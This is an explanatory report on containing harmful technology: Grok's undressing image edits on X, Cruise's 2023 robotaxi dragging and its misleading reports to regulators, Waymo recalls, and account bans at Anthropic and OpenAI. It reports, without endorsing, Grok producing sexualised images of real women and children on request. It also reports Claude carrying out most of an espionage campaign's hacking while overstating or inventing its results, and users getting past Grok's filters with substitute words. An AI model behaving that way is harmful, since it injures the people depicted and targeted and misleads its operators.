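In late December 2025 the social network X began letting users alter photographs by asking Grok, an AI chatbot, in a public reply. Many asked it to undress women whose pictures they had found on the site, and some of the results showed children. Elon Musk controls both X, which deployed Grok, and xAI, which developed it and now calls itself SpaceX Super Intelligence, so he could have stopped the feature without anyone else's help. OpenAI had dealt with GPT-4o's flattery by returning to an earlier version, but xAI kept image editing running and restricted it in steps.

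### From launch to the January restrictions

Newswav dates the editing feature to 29 December. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) explains why it spread abuse so easily. Making a sexual image of a real person used to take four steps: finding a tool, obtaining a photograph, generating the image in private and publishing it somewhere else. On X, the photograph was often already posted, and a single reply to it generated and published the image.

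The first warnings came within days. On 1 January Grok's account posted a reply about "isolated cases" in which users had obtained images of minors in minimal clothing, according to Kotaku. Grok generated the reply, so it doesn't prove that anybody at xAI had investigated, but the complaint it answered was public. On 5 January the UK's communications regulator, Ofcom, contacted X and gave it until 9 January to explain itself, RTTNews reported. By 7 January the magazine Wired had found that Grok's website and app would make far more graphic images than those on X.

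xAI and X then introduced three restrictions:

| Date | Restriction | What stayed open |
|---|---|---|
| 9 January | Only paying subscribers could make or edit images by replying to Grok on X | Subscribers' requests, editing on X's desktop site and through a menu in its app, and the separate Grok app |
| 14 January | A filter to stop the Grok account from editing photographs of real people into revealing clothing, for all users | The separate app and website, according to a later lawsuit by Virginia |
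| 14 January | A geographic block on making images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing on X, where the law forbids it | Users in other countries, and the separate app and website |

The paywall blocked only the most visible route to the image editor. TechSpot found that anyone using X's app could still open it by holding down on an image, and Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) noted that the separate Grok app remained free. Lawmakers and victims called the measure "insulting" and "not effective" (Nolan, 2026, *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation*). A paywall deters casual users and gives the company a payment record for those who continue, but the company also earns money from them.

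The second round of restrictions was stricter, and X's safety team, quoted by DW, said the filter also applied to paying subscribers. The geographic block still has a gap because it depends on where the user is. It stops someone in Britain from making such an image, but someone in a country that permits it can still make one of a woman in Britain.

The first restriction came 11 days after the launch and the filter came after 16 days. Few businesses can have relied on an editing feature less than two weeks old, so such reliance is unlikely to explain the delay, although O'Brien and colleagues expected it to make companies hesitate to withdraw a system. Virginia's attorney general offers a commercial explanation, which is that weak safeguards helped Grok catch up with its competitors.

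### Counting the images

The most widely quoted figure comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group. It took a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok made over 11 days, and used AI to help classify them. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sample, or 65%, were sexualised, which implies a total of about 3 million. The group also estimated that 23,338 sexualised images showed children.

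A sample of 20,000 is large enough to estimate the 65% figure to within about one percentage point, if the images were classified correctly. The figure for children is less certain. It implies only about 101 such images in the sample, so sampling error alone could put the true total between roughly 19,000 and 28,000.

Classification is a larger worry than sample size. In the later study by Fontana and colleagues, a human reviewer rejected 42% of the cases that an AI model had flagged, although that study used a different model for a different task. According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, CCDH also cautioned that it had not examined the original photographs or prompts, or established whether anyone had consented. Its figure of 3 million therefore covers realistic sexualised pictures, some of which may show invented people or users who asked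 for pictures of themselves.

The New York Times separately counted the images Grok posted over nine days. According to the count as quoted by the North Carolina Department of Justice, Grok posted 4.4 million images, of which at least 41%, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. This figure is lower than CCDH's but compatible with it, since it leaves out men and covers a shorter period.

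At CCDH's average of about 273,000 sexualised images a day, xAI would have prevented about 2.2 million of the 3 million if it had switched image editing off completely on 1 January, when Grok's account posted the reply about minors. The number would be higher if requests were growing as the trend spread.

### What researchers found after the restrictions

In January, North Carolina's attorney general, Jeff Jackson, accepted that xAI's measures appeared to have reduced the number of sexualised images, but he was demanding further action. The best evidence on what remained is a study by Fontana and colleagues at Delft University of Technology. They collected about 2 million public Grok conversations between 19 February and 27 March 2026, well after all three restrictions, by visiting at random times each day the page that lists Grok's replies.

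Grok had made an image in 51,477 of these conversations, and the researchers could still retrieve the pictures in 50,041. An AI model flagged 2,643 in which a user appeared to have asked for an intimate image of a real person and received one. A human reviewer confirmed 1,526 of these, or 3.05% of the 50,041. Excluding 57 in which users presented themselves as the person in the picture lowers the rate to 2.94%. X or its users may have deleted some of the missing pictures, perhaps because they were abusive. Even if every conversation with missing pictures had been a further case, the rate would have stayed below 6%.

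So the abuse continued after the restrictions. They may well have stopped most of it, but comparing the 3% with January's 65% or 41% does not show this. The January counts covered sexualised images of any kind, while the Delft team counted only explicit requests about real people that Grok fulfilled. The team has no sample from before the restrictions and says it cannot tell whether the rate rose or fell. Its sample also leaves out requests that the filter refused, because it contains only conversations that produced an image, so the study cannot show what share the filter blocked.

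The filter may have caught obvious requests and missed others with the same effect. X had described it as a measure against "revealing clothing such as bikinis", but only 5.2% of the confirmed cases involved a change into swimwear, whereas 60.4% involved making clothes more revealing and 28.4% a particular costume, sometimes copied from a second picture that the user attached. The researchers also cite Lefkowitz, who audited 43 incidents and identified substitute words that users used to get past the safeguards. They recommend checking the whole exchange, including the source photograph and earlier edits, before Grok publishes anything, because several edits that look harmless separately can add up to a sexual image.

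Closing accounts would also have helped, but only partly. The confirmed cases came from 839 users. The nine most active accounted for a fifth of the cases, and most users appeared only once. If the paywall was working, all of these users were paying customers, so X should have been able to identify them.

About a quarter of the people in the images were private individuals. This figure is rough because the AI model that sorted people by public role agreed with human reviewers only 52% of the time. The model agreed with reviewers much more often on apparent gender, and 81% of the people appeared to be women or girls.

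The Delft study covers only public conversations on X. Wired did a less systematic check of Grok's own website in June. It found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still available there, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026), and guides to getting round the restrictions were circulating openly. Filtering new requests doesn't remove existing pictures, which someone has to find and delete.

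### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

xAI had contained an earlier failure much faster. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages on X, some of them praising Hitler, after a change to the code and instructions behind its public replies. In its apology, xAI put the time that the change was active at 16 hours. It identified the lines that had led Grok to echo extremist posts, removed them and published the new system prompt.

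That fault was easier to repair because the company could delete the faulty lines without losing anything it wanted to keep. In January 2026, however, people used the same feature both to undress strangers in photos and to change the background of holiday pictures. A company in that position can suspend the whole feature while it builds a filter, which interrupts harmless use for a time, or leave it on and accept further harm, as xAI mostly did.

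Publishing instructions also lets outsiders check them. In its 2026 lawsuit, Virginia quotes published instructions that told Grok to "assume good intent" and said that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily mean that someone is under age.

### The company's account

In public the company has put most of the responsibility on users. According to ForkLog, Musk wrote on 14 January that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok, "literally zero", and that Grok made images only when users asked. He acknowledged that "hostile hacks" might produce unexpected results. CCDH had by then found images of children in bikinis, but Musk's claim covered only naked images, so both could be true.

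By November the company was calling sexual content involving minors, real or generated, "abhorrent", according to a statement quoted in AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026). It said it tests and adjusts its protections as abusers change tactics, acts against accounts and notifies the police. Techdirt reports that police have arrested several people for making child sexual abuse material with Grok, in some cases after X reported them to the national clearing house for such material. The company has also brought at least three federal lawsuits against users.

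Critics answer that the company designed a product that made the abuse easy. Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025, according to internal documents cited in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). Virginia argues that most other large developers had built their products to refuse such requests. Prosecuting users is compatible with better safeguards, but it comes after the harm and is slow when hundreds of people are involved.

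### Blocks, investigations and lawsuits

Indonesia suspended access to Grok on 10 January and Malaysia ordered temporary restrictions the next day, before X announced its filter on 14 January. The timing is consistent with the blocks having put pressure on X, though Ofcom opened its formal investigation in the same week and public anger was growing anyway. A national block stops harmless uses of the chatbot as well as harmful ones, and it cannot protect the country's citizens from users abroad.

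Ofcom's investigation began on 12 January and was still open in early December. It covers X's duties under the Online Safety Act but not xAI, according to MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI*. In February and March, Ofcom's researchers tested X and Grok with their own accounts. The only result recorded so far in Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) is that X closed a gap that had let accounts without proof of age access pornography in certain circumstances. Ofcom says this gap was not directly related to the reports about Grok. On 14 October, Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content to speed it up. It has not yet issued a provisional finding. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

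Ofcom can also ask a court to have X blocked in Britain, but this power is poorly suited to emergencies. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a parliamentary committee, Ofcom's director of online safety explains that even a temporary order requires nearly as much evidence as a full one (Griffiths, 2026). He suggests that Parliament consider giving Ofcom the power to make companies take interim steps in urgent cases. Without that power, Ofcom depended on X's willingness to act during the weeks when Grok was producing the most sexualised images.

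The European Commission opened its own investigation early in 2026 under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The investigation had reached no outcome by 3 December. Vergnolle found that X had published three annual risk reports without assessing Grok in any of them, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". X may argue that a chatbot falls outside those reports, but Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X or closely enough related to it to belong there. A separate EU ban on AI "nudification" tools began to apply in the week of 3 December. Vergnolle doubts that new rules will help much if nobody enforces the existing ones.

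People whose pictures Grok altered have also gone to court. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued on 15 January over images that included altered photographs of her as a child. She said she had asked publicly and privately for the images to be removed, without success, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk's xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026). An anonymous woman filed a class action eight days later, and three minors filed another in March. Public authorities have sued too. Baltimore did so in March, Virginia and Oregon in November, and New Mexico on 1 December, in a suit that names Musk personally, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026). SpaceX, which now owns both companies, put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million in its stock-market filing, according to Clubic.

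### Removal within 48 hours

Most of the people shown in the images never used Grok, so closing an account or refunding a subscription would not help them. They usually need the picture removed first. Since May 2026, the US Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explains in Hays Post's *FTC* (2026) that this duty covers deepfakes and copies of the image.

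A removal request is simple. Under Playboy's public notice, for example, *Report and Remove Nonconsensual Intimate Images (TAKE IT DOWN Act)*, a request needs a signature, enough information to find the image, a short statement that the person shown did not consent, and contact details. A representative may send it. The person doesn't have to show who made the image or how. If the platform has not acted after 48 hours, they can report it to the FTC, which enforces the duty to remove the image.

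An earlier experiment on X shows why a legal deadline might matter. In a 2024 audit described by Fontana and colleagues, Qiwei and colleagues reported some images to X as non-consensual nudity and others as breaches of copyright. X promptly removed the images reported for copyright, but removed none of the others within three weeks. X could evidently take images down quickly, and the Act tries to get non-consensual sexual images removed just as fast.

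The right still has large gaps. The 48 hours start when the victim makes a request, so the picture stays up until she learns that it exists, and she may need to find every page on which it appears. The Act also defines intimate images by nudity and sexual acts, which probably excludes many of the bikini pictures. Removing a post may not remove the picture either. CCDH found that images remained available at their direct URLs after the posts had gone, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. On 15 January, before the duty applied, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X.

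There is little evidence on compliance since May. The FTC sent warning letters to a dozen websites on 20 May, Newsroom America reported, and in September it published instructions for people whose requests had gone unanswered. Neither step provides data on how many requests platforms receive or how many they meet in time. Cuevas and Ribeiro, cited by Fontana and colleagues, studied three forums for making such images and found that new US regulation had not suppressed the activity. Their study tests whether the law deters people from making images, which a removal duty can do only indirectly. To test the duty itself, researchers could repeat the 2024 experiment on X and see whether X now treats reports of non-consensual nudity as it treated copyright complaints then.

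## Stopping a driverless car safely: Cruise in 2023 and robotaxi fleets since

xAI could have switched off Grok's image editor without endangering anyone. A driverless car needs a safe place to stop, and it can injure people on the way there. On 2 October 2023 a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a San Francisco company that General Motors (GM) controlled, ran over a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. It stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

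California suspended Cruise's permit three weeks later, partly because the company had not told regulators about the dragging. Cruise (2024) later published two investigations it had commissioned. Exponent, an engineering consultancy, reconstructed the crash, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel traced what employees knew and whom they told.

### The collision and the pull-over

The pedestrian was crossing against a red signal when a Nissan with a human driver hit her. The driver fled. Exponent's timeline counts from the moment the robotaxi first touched her:

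| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking. The robotaxi is in the next lane at 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi begins to brake and steer right |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop, for less than a tenth of a second |
| 1.83 | It moves off again to pull over, reaching 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | A fault in its wheel readings triggers an immediate stop |
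| 8.8 | It stops for good |

The robotaxi's first contact with the pedestrian was probably unavoidable. The car would have had to start braking the instant she landed, and Exponent puts a human driver's response time at 1.1 seconds or more even for an expected hazard. The car had tracked the pedestrian and the Nissan accurately, but its planning software did not account for a possible collision between them. Braking a little sooner might have softened the impact, though Exponent did not calculate by how much.

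The second movement was avoidable. The response of Cruise's software to a collision depended partly on which part of the car was hit. Just before the impact, the car's lidar (laser sensors) clearly detected only the woman's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, which it treated as less severe than a frontal one, so it ordered a stop in the outermost lane instead of an emergency stop. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so it drove on.

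The software was wrong about where she was. Better recognition of people would not have prevented what happened, because after a collision the software treated anything other than a vehicle as if it were a person. Exponent adds that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on.

The car's software did not detect that the car was dragging someone. The car stopped because its left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which the software classified as a malfunction. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, reportedly told colleagues the next day that this was fortunate, since the cars could travel up to 100 feet or a full block while looking for a place to stop.

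### The safe state of a car

In driving regulation, the safe state is called the minimal risk condition. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) defines it as a low-risk condition that the vehicle adopts automatically when its driving system fails, or when a human driver does not take over properly on request. Which condition carries the least risk depends on what has failed and where the car is. Cruise ranked malfunctions in five "degraded states", each with its own response:

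| State | Problem | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless fault that needs servicing | Finish the shift |
| 2 | Tolerable fault in a safety system | Finish the trip under tighter limits, then return to the depot |
| 3 | Weakened driving performance | Pull over somewhere safe, park and flash the hazard lights |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slow gradually while steering clear of junctions and similar places, then park |
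| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stop quickly in the current lane |

The scheme requires a less capable car to do less before it stops. Pulling over is usually better than stopping in traffic, where another vehicle may run into the car. Cruise later issued a recall for unexpected braking, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* identifies rear-end collisions as the danger.

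But pulling over is safer only if the car can detect what is around and underneath it. After a collision it may be unable to, even when every component works. The robotaxi had no relevant hardware or software malfunction when it hit the woman, so it would have counted as fit to drive under the table. After contact with anything that might be a person, staying put until somebody has checked around and under the car seems the better default. The drawback is that more cars would block traffic after minor bumps.

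Robotaxi companies also employ remote assistants, who see a car's data and help it with situations it cannot resolve alone. According to an interviewer's notes, one of Cruise's assistants in Arizona could "see and hear the bumps", and another saw the car already pulling over. An assistant would have had to understand the scene and send a command within the seven seconds that the second movement lasted, so remote assistance is a poor kill switch for this kind of accident. It was more useful afterwards, when firefighters and other responders could tell the assistants to keep the car still.

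### What Cruise knew and whom it told

Cruise detected the second movement fairly quickly. A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood that indicated how far the car had travelled. The car's full 45-second video was ready at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system alerted no one until 6:28, after the rest of the data had uploaded. At 3:45, about six hours after the crash, engineering director Matt Wood told colleagues that the car had apparently moved with the woman underneath. Managers discussed the dragging at meetings at 6:00 and 6:45.

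They left the company's public statement unchanged. Until that afternoon, staff kept telling journalists that the car had come to "a complete stop immediately" after the impact. Officials received very different amounts of information:

| Date and time | Recipient | What Cruise disclosed about the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| 3 October, 10:30 a.m. | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator | Nothing in the meeting, where the video kept failing. A full copy followed at 1:40 p.m. |
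| 3 October, 11:30 a.m. | DMV | No spoken account. The two sides dispute which video Cruise played |
| 3 October, about 12:30 p.m. | California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) | Nothing in a phone call. A full account followed on 19 October |
| 3 October, 2:37 p.m. | NHTSA, first written report | Nothing |
| 3 October, 3:30 p.m. | City transport, police and fire officials | Confirmed it after they saw it on the video and asked |
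| 10 October | NHTSA, second written report | Nothing. The report stated that there were "no updates" |
| 3 November | NHTSA, third written report | Described it |

Cruise planned to play the video at the meetings and wait for questions. This worked only with city officials, because the picture was clear. Before the NHTSA meeting, a Cruise lawyer had called the car's movement the "biggest issue", according to notes taken at the time, but nobody mentioned it when the video failed.

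Cruise's written reports to NHTSA omitted the dragging, which a connection problem could not explain. NHTSA's instructions were to include details from before, during and after the crash. Cruise left the drafting to a paralegal, who did not know about the dragging when he filed the first report. For the second, he asked colleagues whether there was any news, in particular about the pedestrian. One replied "Unfortunately no", meaning there was no news about her medical condition, but the paralegal took it to mean there was no news at all. Cruise did not require a lawyer to check a report that contained no changes.

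Cruise had an incident-response playbook, but one employee told Quinn Emanuel that staff had abandoned it as "too manually intensive". More than 200 people passed through the company's emergency channel, and no single person was responsible for ensuring every regulator got the same facts. By the evening of 3 October, executives had decided to disband the emergency group.

Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. Its strongest argument is that Cruise sent one regulator the full video the same day, which Cruise would be unlikely to do if it were trying to hide the dragging. But the firm did not interview any regulators, and it was working for both Cruise and GM. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, notes that the firm's report describes Cruise's internal discussions at length but omits GM's.

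Cruise made a more serious admission in November 2024, when it accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation. The U.S. Attorney's Office for Northern California announced this in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The charge concerned the written report, while Quinn Emanuel had relied heavily on what happened in the meetings. Even so, the admission is hard to reconcile with the law firm's finding.

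### Three weeks to a pause

Shortly after noon on 3 October, Cruise's engineers and safety staff asked whether to take the fleet off the road until they had a quick fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer, Gil West, decided that the data did not justify doing so. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case", meaning an extremely rare event.

Cruise had driven about five million miles by then. One such event in that distance is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in a million miles to one in 200 million. Cruise therefore could not tell from its driving record whether the danger was high or negligible. The case for a temporary stop was that Cruise knew the software could drag a person and did not yet know how often this might happen.

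Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) followed about three weeks of simulations and searches through old driving data. It estimates that a collision of this kind with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. For a fleet that drives a million miles a month, that would be once every ten months to about eight years.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, citing the car's behaviour after the collision and the company's failure to disclose it. Cruise paused its driverless fleet everywhere on 26 October, 23 days after Wood's message. It spent almost all of that time deciding to do so. In the meantime, Cruise might have been able to set its cars to stay put after every collision, a crude short-term measure of the kind Brennen recommends preparing before deployment.

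Cruise took a month to fix the software fault. By 2 November it had an update that it said would have kept the car stationary. The failure to disclose harmed the company more than the fault did. Its chief executive and other senior managers left, and it cut 24% of its workforce in December.

Three authorities imposed penalties, all for incomplete or false reporting rather than for the dragging:

- The CPUC fined Cruise $112,500, the maximum, at $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which it withheld information, according to Claims Journal (2024). Cruise had offered to pay $75,000.
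- Cruise paid $1.5 million under a consent order with NHTSA, which also required a plan for better reporting and quarterly meetings.
- The criminal case ended in a $500,000 fine and a three-year agreement, under which prosecutors can revive the charge if Cruise breaks the terms.

The injured woman's recourse was private, through a reported settlement with Cruise (ABC7 News, *Cruise fined for delaying report on SF robotaxi dragging incident*, 2024).

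GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis on 10 December 2024, citing the considerable time and resources the business would need (GM, 2024). The suspension had made the business slower and more expensive to build, but GM gave a commercial reason, so the crash was probably only one cause of the closure.

### Recalls without a garage

In a vehicle recall, a company formally notifies the regulator that a product has a safety defect and provides a remedy. For a robotaxi the remedy is usually new software, which the company sends to its cars over the air. Cruise and GM owned all the cars affected by the 2023 recall, so they had no customers to notify or persuade to visit a garage.

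This is the closest thing a fleet has to a rollback, but the company normally installs a newer version instead of an older one. Cruise could not have solved its problem by going back. The recall covered 950 copies of its driverless software and dated the defect to October 2021, so every recent version had it. In such a case, the fastest remedy is to temporarily limit where or when the cars drive.

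Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, used such a limit in April 2026, after one of its empty cars drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. On faster roads, its cars could slow down for a flooded lane without stopping, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). All the affected cars had an interim update by 20 April, the day of the incident, Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* reports. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and Waymo was still working on a permanent fix in May, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis After Vehicle Drove on a Flooded Road* (2026).

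Waymo issued a recall that summer because its cars sometimes drove at speed through closed construction zones on freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to the cars failing to recognise a zone or giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving across the fleet while it worked on the software, according to CyberGuy's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*. The cars remained available on ordinary streets. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Because They Might Enter Freeway Construction* reports at least 13 incidents in Phoenix and the San Francisco area before this recall, whereas the flood recall had followed a single reported incident.

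Sending an update is much easier than showing that it works. In autumn 2025 NHTSA began investigating Waymo cars that slowed or stopped for a school bus and then drove on while the bus's lights were flashing. Waymo updated the software on 17 November and said its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers. The school district in Austin, Texas, told NHTSA of five more incidents that month, after Waymo had said it had updated the software to resolve the issue, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The district wanted the cars kept away from schools at the start and end of the school day, which would have prevented most such incidents with little inconvenience to other passengers. Waymo agreed to a recall in December and promised further fixes as necessary.

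### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco affected up to 130,000 customers and put out traffic lights across the city. Videos showed Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday. The surge in requests for confirmation created a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

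A small excess of requests can cause such delays. Suppose 40 assistants each answer two requests a minute, or 80 in total, while the cars send 100. The queue grows by 20 a minute, so after half an hour 600 cars are waiting, and the next one will wait seven and a half minutes. If it waits in a junction, it may hold up other robotaxis, which then need help too.

Photographs from the power cut showed robotaxis blocking one another. According to an analysis by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance treats each car separately. Waiting for confirmation is a reasonable safe state for one car but becomes a hazard when hundreds do it at once, so a company also has to test it for the whole fleet.

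Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive. This staged, fleet-wide stop was safer than shutting the cars down where they were. The confirmation rule dated from Waymo's early deployment and had worked in smaller outages, ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reports. Waymo responded with an update that alerts cars when a power cut affects a whole area, so they can proceed with less help.

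### Why robotaxi incidents leave better records

Outsiders can follow the Cruise crash to within a hundredth of a second, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how many harmful answers GPT-4o gave in April 2025. One reason is that a crash happens at a known time and place, often in front of witnesses, and the car's cameras and sensors record it. Harm from a chatbot, by contrast, may develop over weeks of private conversation.

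NHTSA's Standing General Order also requires companies to report crashes. As issued in 2021, it covered any crash that caused injury or property damage if automated driving was in use within the preceding 30 seconds. In 2025, NHTSA amended the order to extend the deadline for reporting the most serious crashes from one day to five. Chatbot companies have no comparable duty to report every injury, and California's SB 53 covers only critical safety incidents involving frontier models.

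Two of the reports, together with two incidents that members of the public had posted online, led NHTSA to investigate how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), investigators then analysed 2,759 reports that Cruise had identified, of which 1,113 involved a conflict with a pedestrian. Five of these were collisions, and three caused injuries. The near misses are especially useful because collisions are too rare to reveal much by themselves. NHTSA closed the case in January 2025, after the recall and the end of Cruise's operations.

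The order still misses incidents that aren't crashes, such as a car illegally passing a school bus or blocking a junction. The public learned of those problems from a school district and from videos. The order also relies on companies to write their own reports. NHTSA discovered what Cruise had left out only by watching the video it had requested, and Cruise then amended four reports on other crashes as well. The consent order also required Cruise to report how many miles its cars drove, because a crash count alone cannot show whether a fleet is becoming safer.

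## Banning a user and hearing the appeal: account enforcement at Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies close users' accounts far more often than they withdraw models. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million bans between January and June 2026. A ban affects only one customer, so it is far less disruptive than rolling back a model or grounding a fleet of robotaxis. But it cannot prevent harm that the person can do without the account, and companies sometimes ban the wrong person.

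### From automated flag to ban

There are too many conversations for people to read them all, so software screens them first. Anthropic uses classifiers, which are versions of its Claude model instructed or fine-tuned to recognise particular kinds of violation. Several can run on the same conversation as it happens, according to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). To detect known images of child sexual abuse, Anthropic uses hash matching, which compares an uploaded image's digital fingerprint with those in a database.

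OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that a trained reviewer reads the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any relevant pattern in the user's behaviour. Context matters because people also write about violence in novels, history essays and anxious questions about the news. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a violation or pass the case on for closer investigation. If OpenAI decides to ban the user, it aims to cut off access immediately. It may also close the user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. Anthropic lists warnings and suspensions as milder options than a ban.

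Sometimes the company also informs a third party. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. It may also alert parents who have linked their account to their teenager's if the teenager seems to be in acute distress. Reports of child sexual abuse material are far more common. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for such material in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic made 15,079. In 84% of Anthropic's reports, hash matching had recognised a known image, which takes little judgement. Hash matching can't identify a planned shooting, so a reviewer who suspects one has to guess what the user intends.

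### An espionage campaign, September 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a group was using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into computer networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

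During the ten-day investigation, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and worked with the authorities. Delaying the bans to study the intruders would have made little sense, since they were already stealing data. The drawback of banning accounts one by one is that the first ban may warn whoever holds the rest.

Outsiders can't tell how long detection took, because Anthropic gives no date for the group's first use of Claude. It says only that the attack's sustained nature eventually triggered detection.

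Closing the accounts cut the attackers off from Claude but did not remove them from any network they had already entered. Anthropic found signs that they had passed lasting access on to other teams. Only the victims could end that access, so notifying them was at least as urgent as the bans. Anthropic does not say how many of the 30 organisations it notified or how soon. The attackers could also switch to another company's model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* notes that such groups may use different models at different points in their work. Anthropic says it informed industry partners, which could help them recognise the same attackers.

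Outsiders can verify little in Anthropic's report. It contains none of the technical traces, such as internet addresses or samples of malicious code, that defenders usually publish so that others can search their own systems, and it gives no evidence for the link to the Chinese state.

Parts of Anthropic's report also cast doubt on how independently the AI worked. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic could see only what happened inside Claude, so its estimate of the human share of the work must be rough. Anthropic also sells AI for cyber defence, which the report recommends. But these doubts concern who was behind the attack and how autonomous it was, and give no reason to think that Anthropic closed the wrong accounts.

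### Tumbler Ridge, February 2026

In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia, and then herself. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that 27 people were injured. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 and had not told the police.

OpenAI's automated system had flagged the account for violent content, and reviewers considered whether she had broken the rules and whether to report her. According to The Republic, the threshold for a report was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. OpenAI said it found no credible or imminent planning. The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen employees debated the case. According to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a campaign page by the law firm Edelson, some of them wanted to contact the Canadian police, but the company's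 leaders decided against it.

An attack eight months away is hard to call imminent, so OpenAI may have applied its rule correctly and still missed a future killer. The rule suited cases where a user announced a date and a place, but it was a poor fit for a dangerous user who had not yet made a plan or had kept it to herself.

The ban also failed to keep her off ChatGPT, and OpenAI had told nobody who could do more than ban her. She opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for recognising returning offenders missed, and the company found it only after her name became public.

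Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI, summoned OpenAI's executives to Ottawa on 24 February. He and his colleagues left the meeting disappointed, and the justice minister, Sean Fraser, threatened legislation, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*. Two days later O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, sent Solomon a letter with these changes and promises:

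- Reviewers can now refer a user to the police even if the conversation does not mention the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental-health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.
- OpenAI will set up direct contacts with Canadian police.
- It will get better at detecting banned users who return, and give priority to the most dangerous.
- It will periodically reassess how sensitive its automated detection of violence should be.
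- ChatGPT will direct people in distress to help in their own country or region.

O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria OpenAI would report the account it had banned in June, and that work on those criteria had started several months earlier, which places it before the shooting. When a company relaxes its threshold, it has a backlog of old cases that would now meet it, including this account. In March Solomon asked OpenAI to review every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to refer it to the police (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*).

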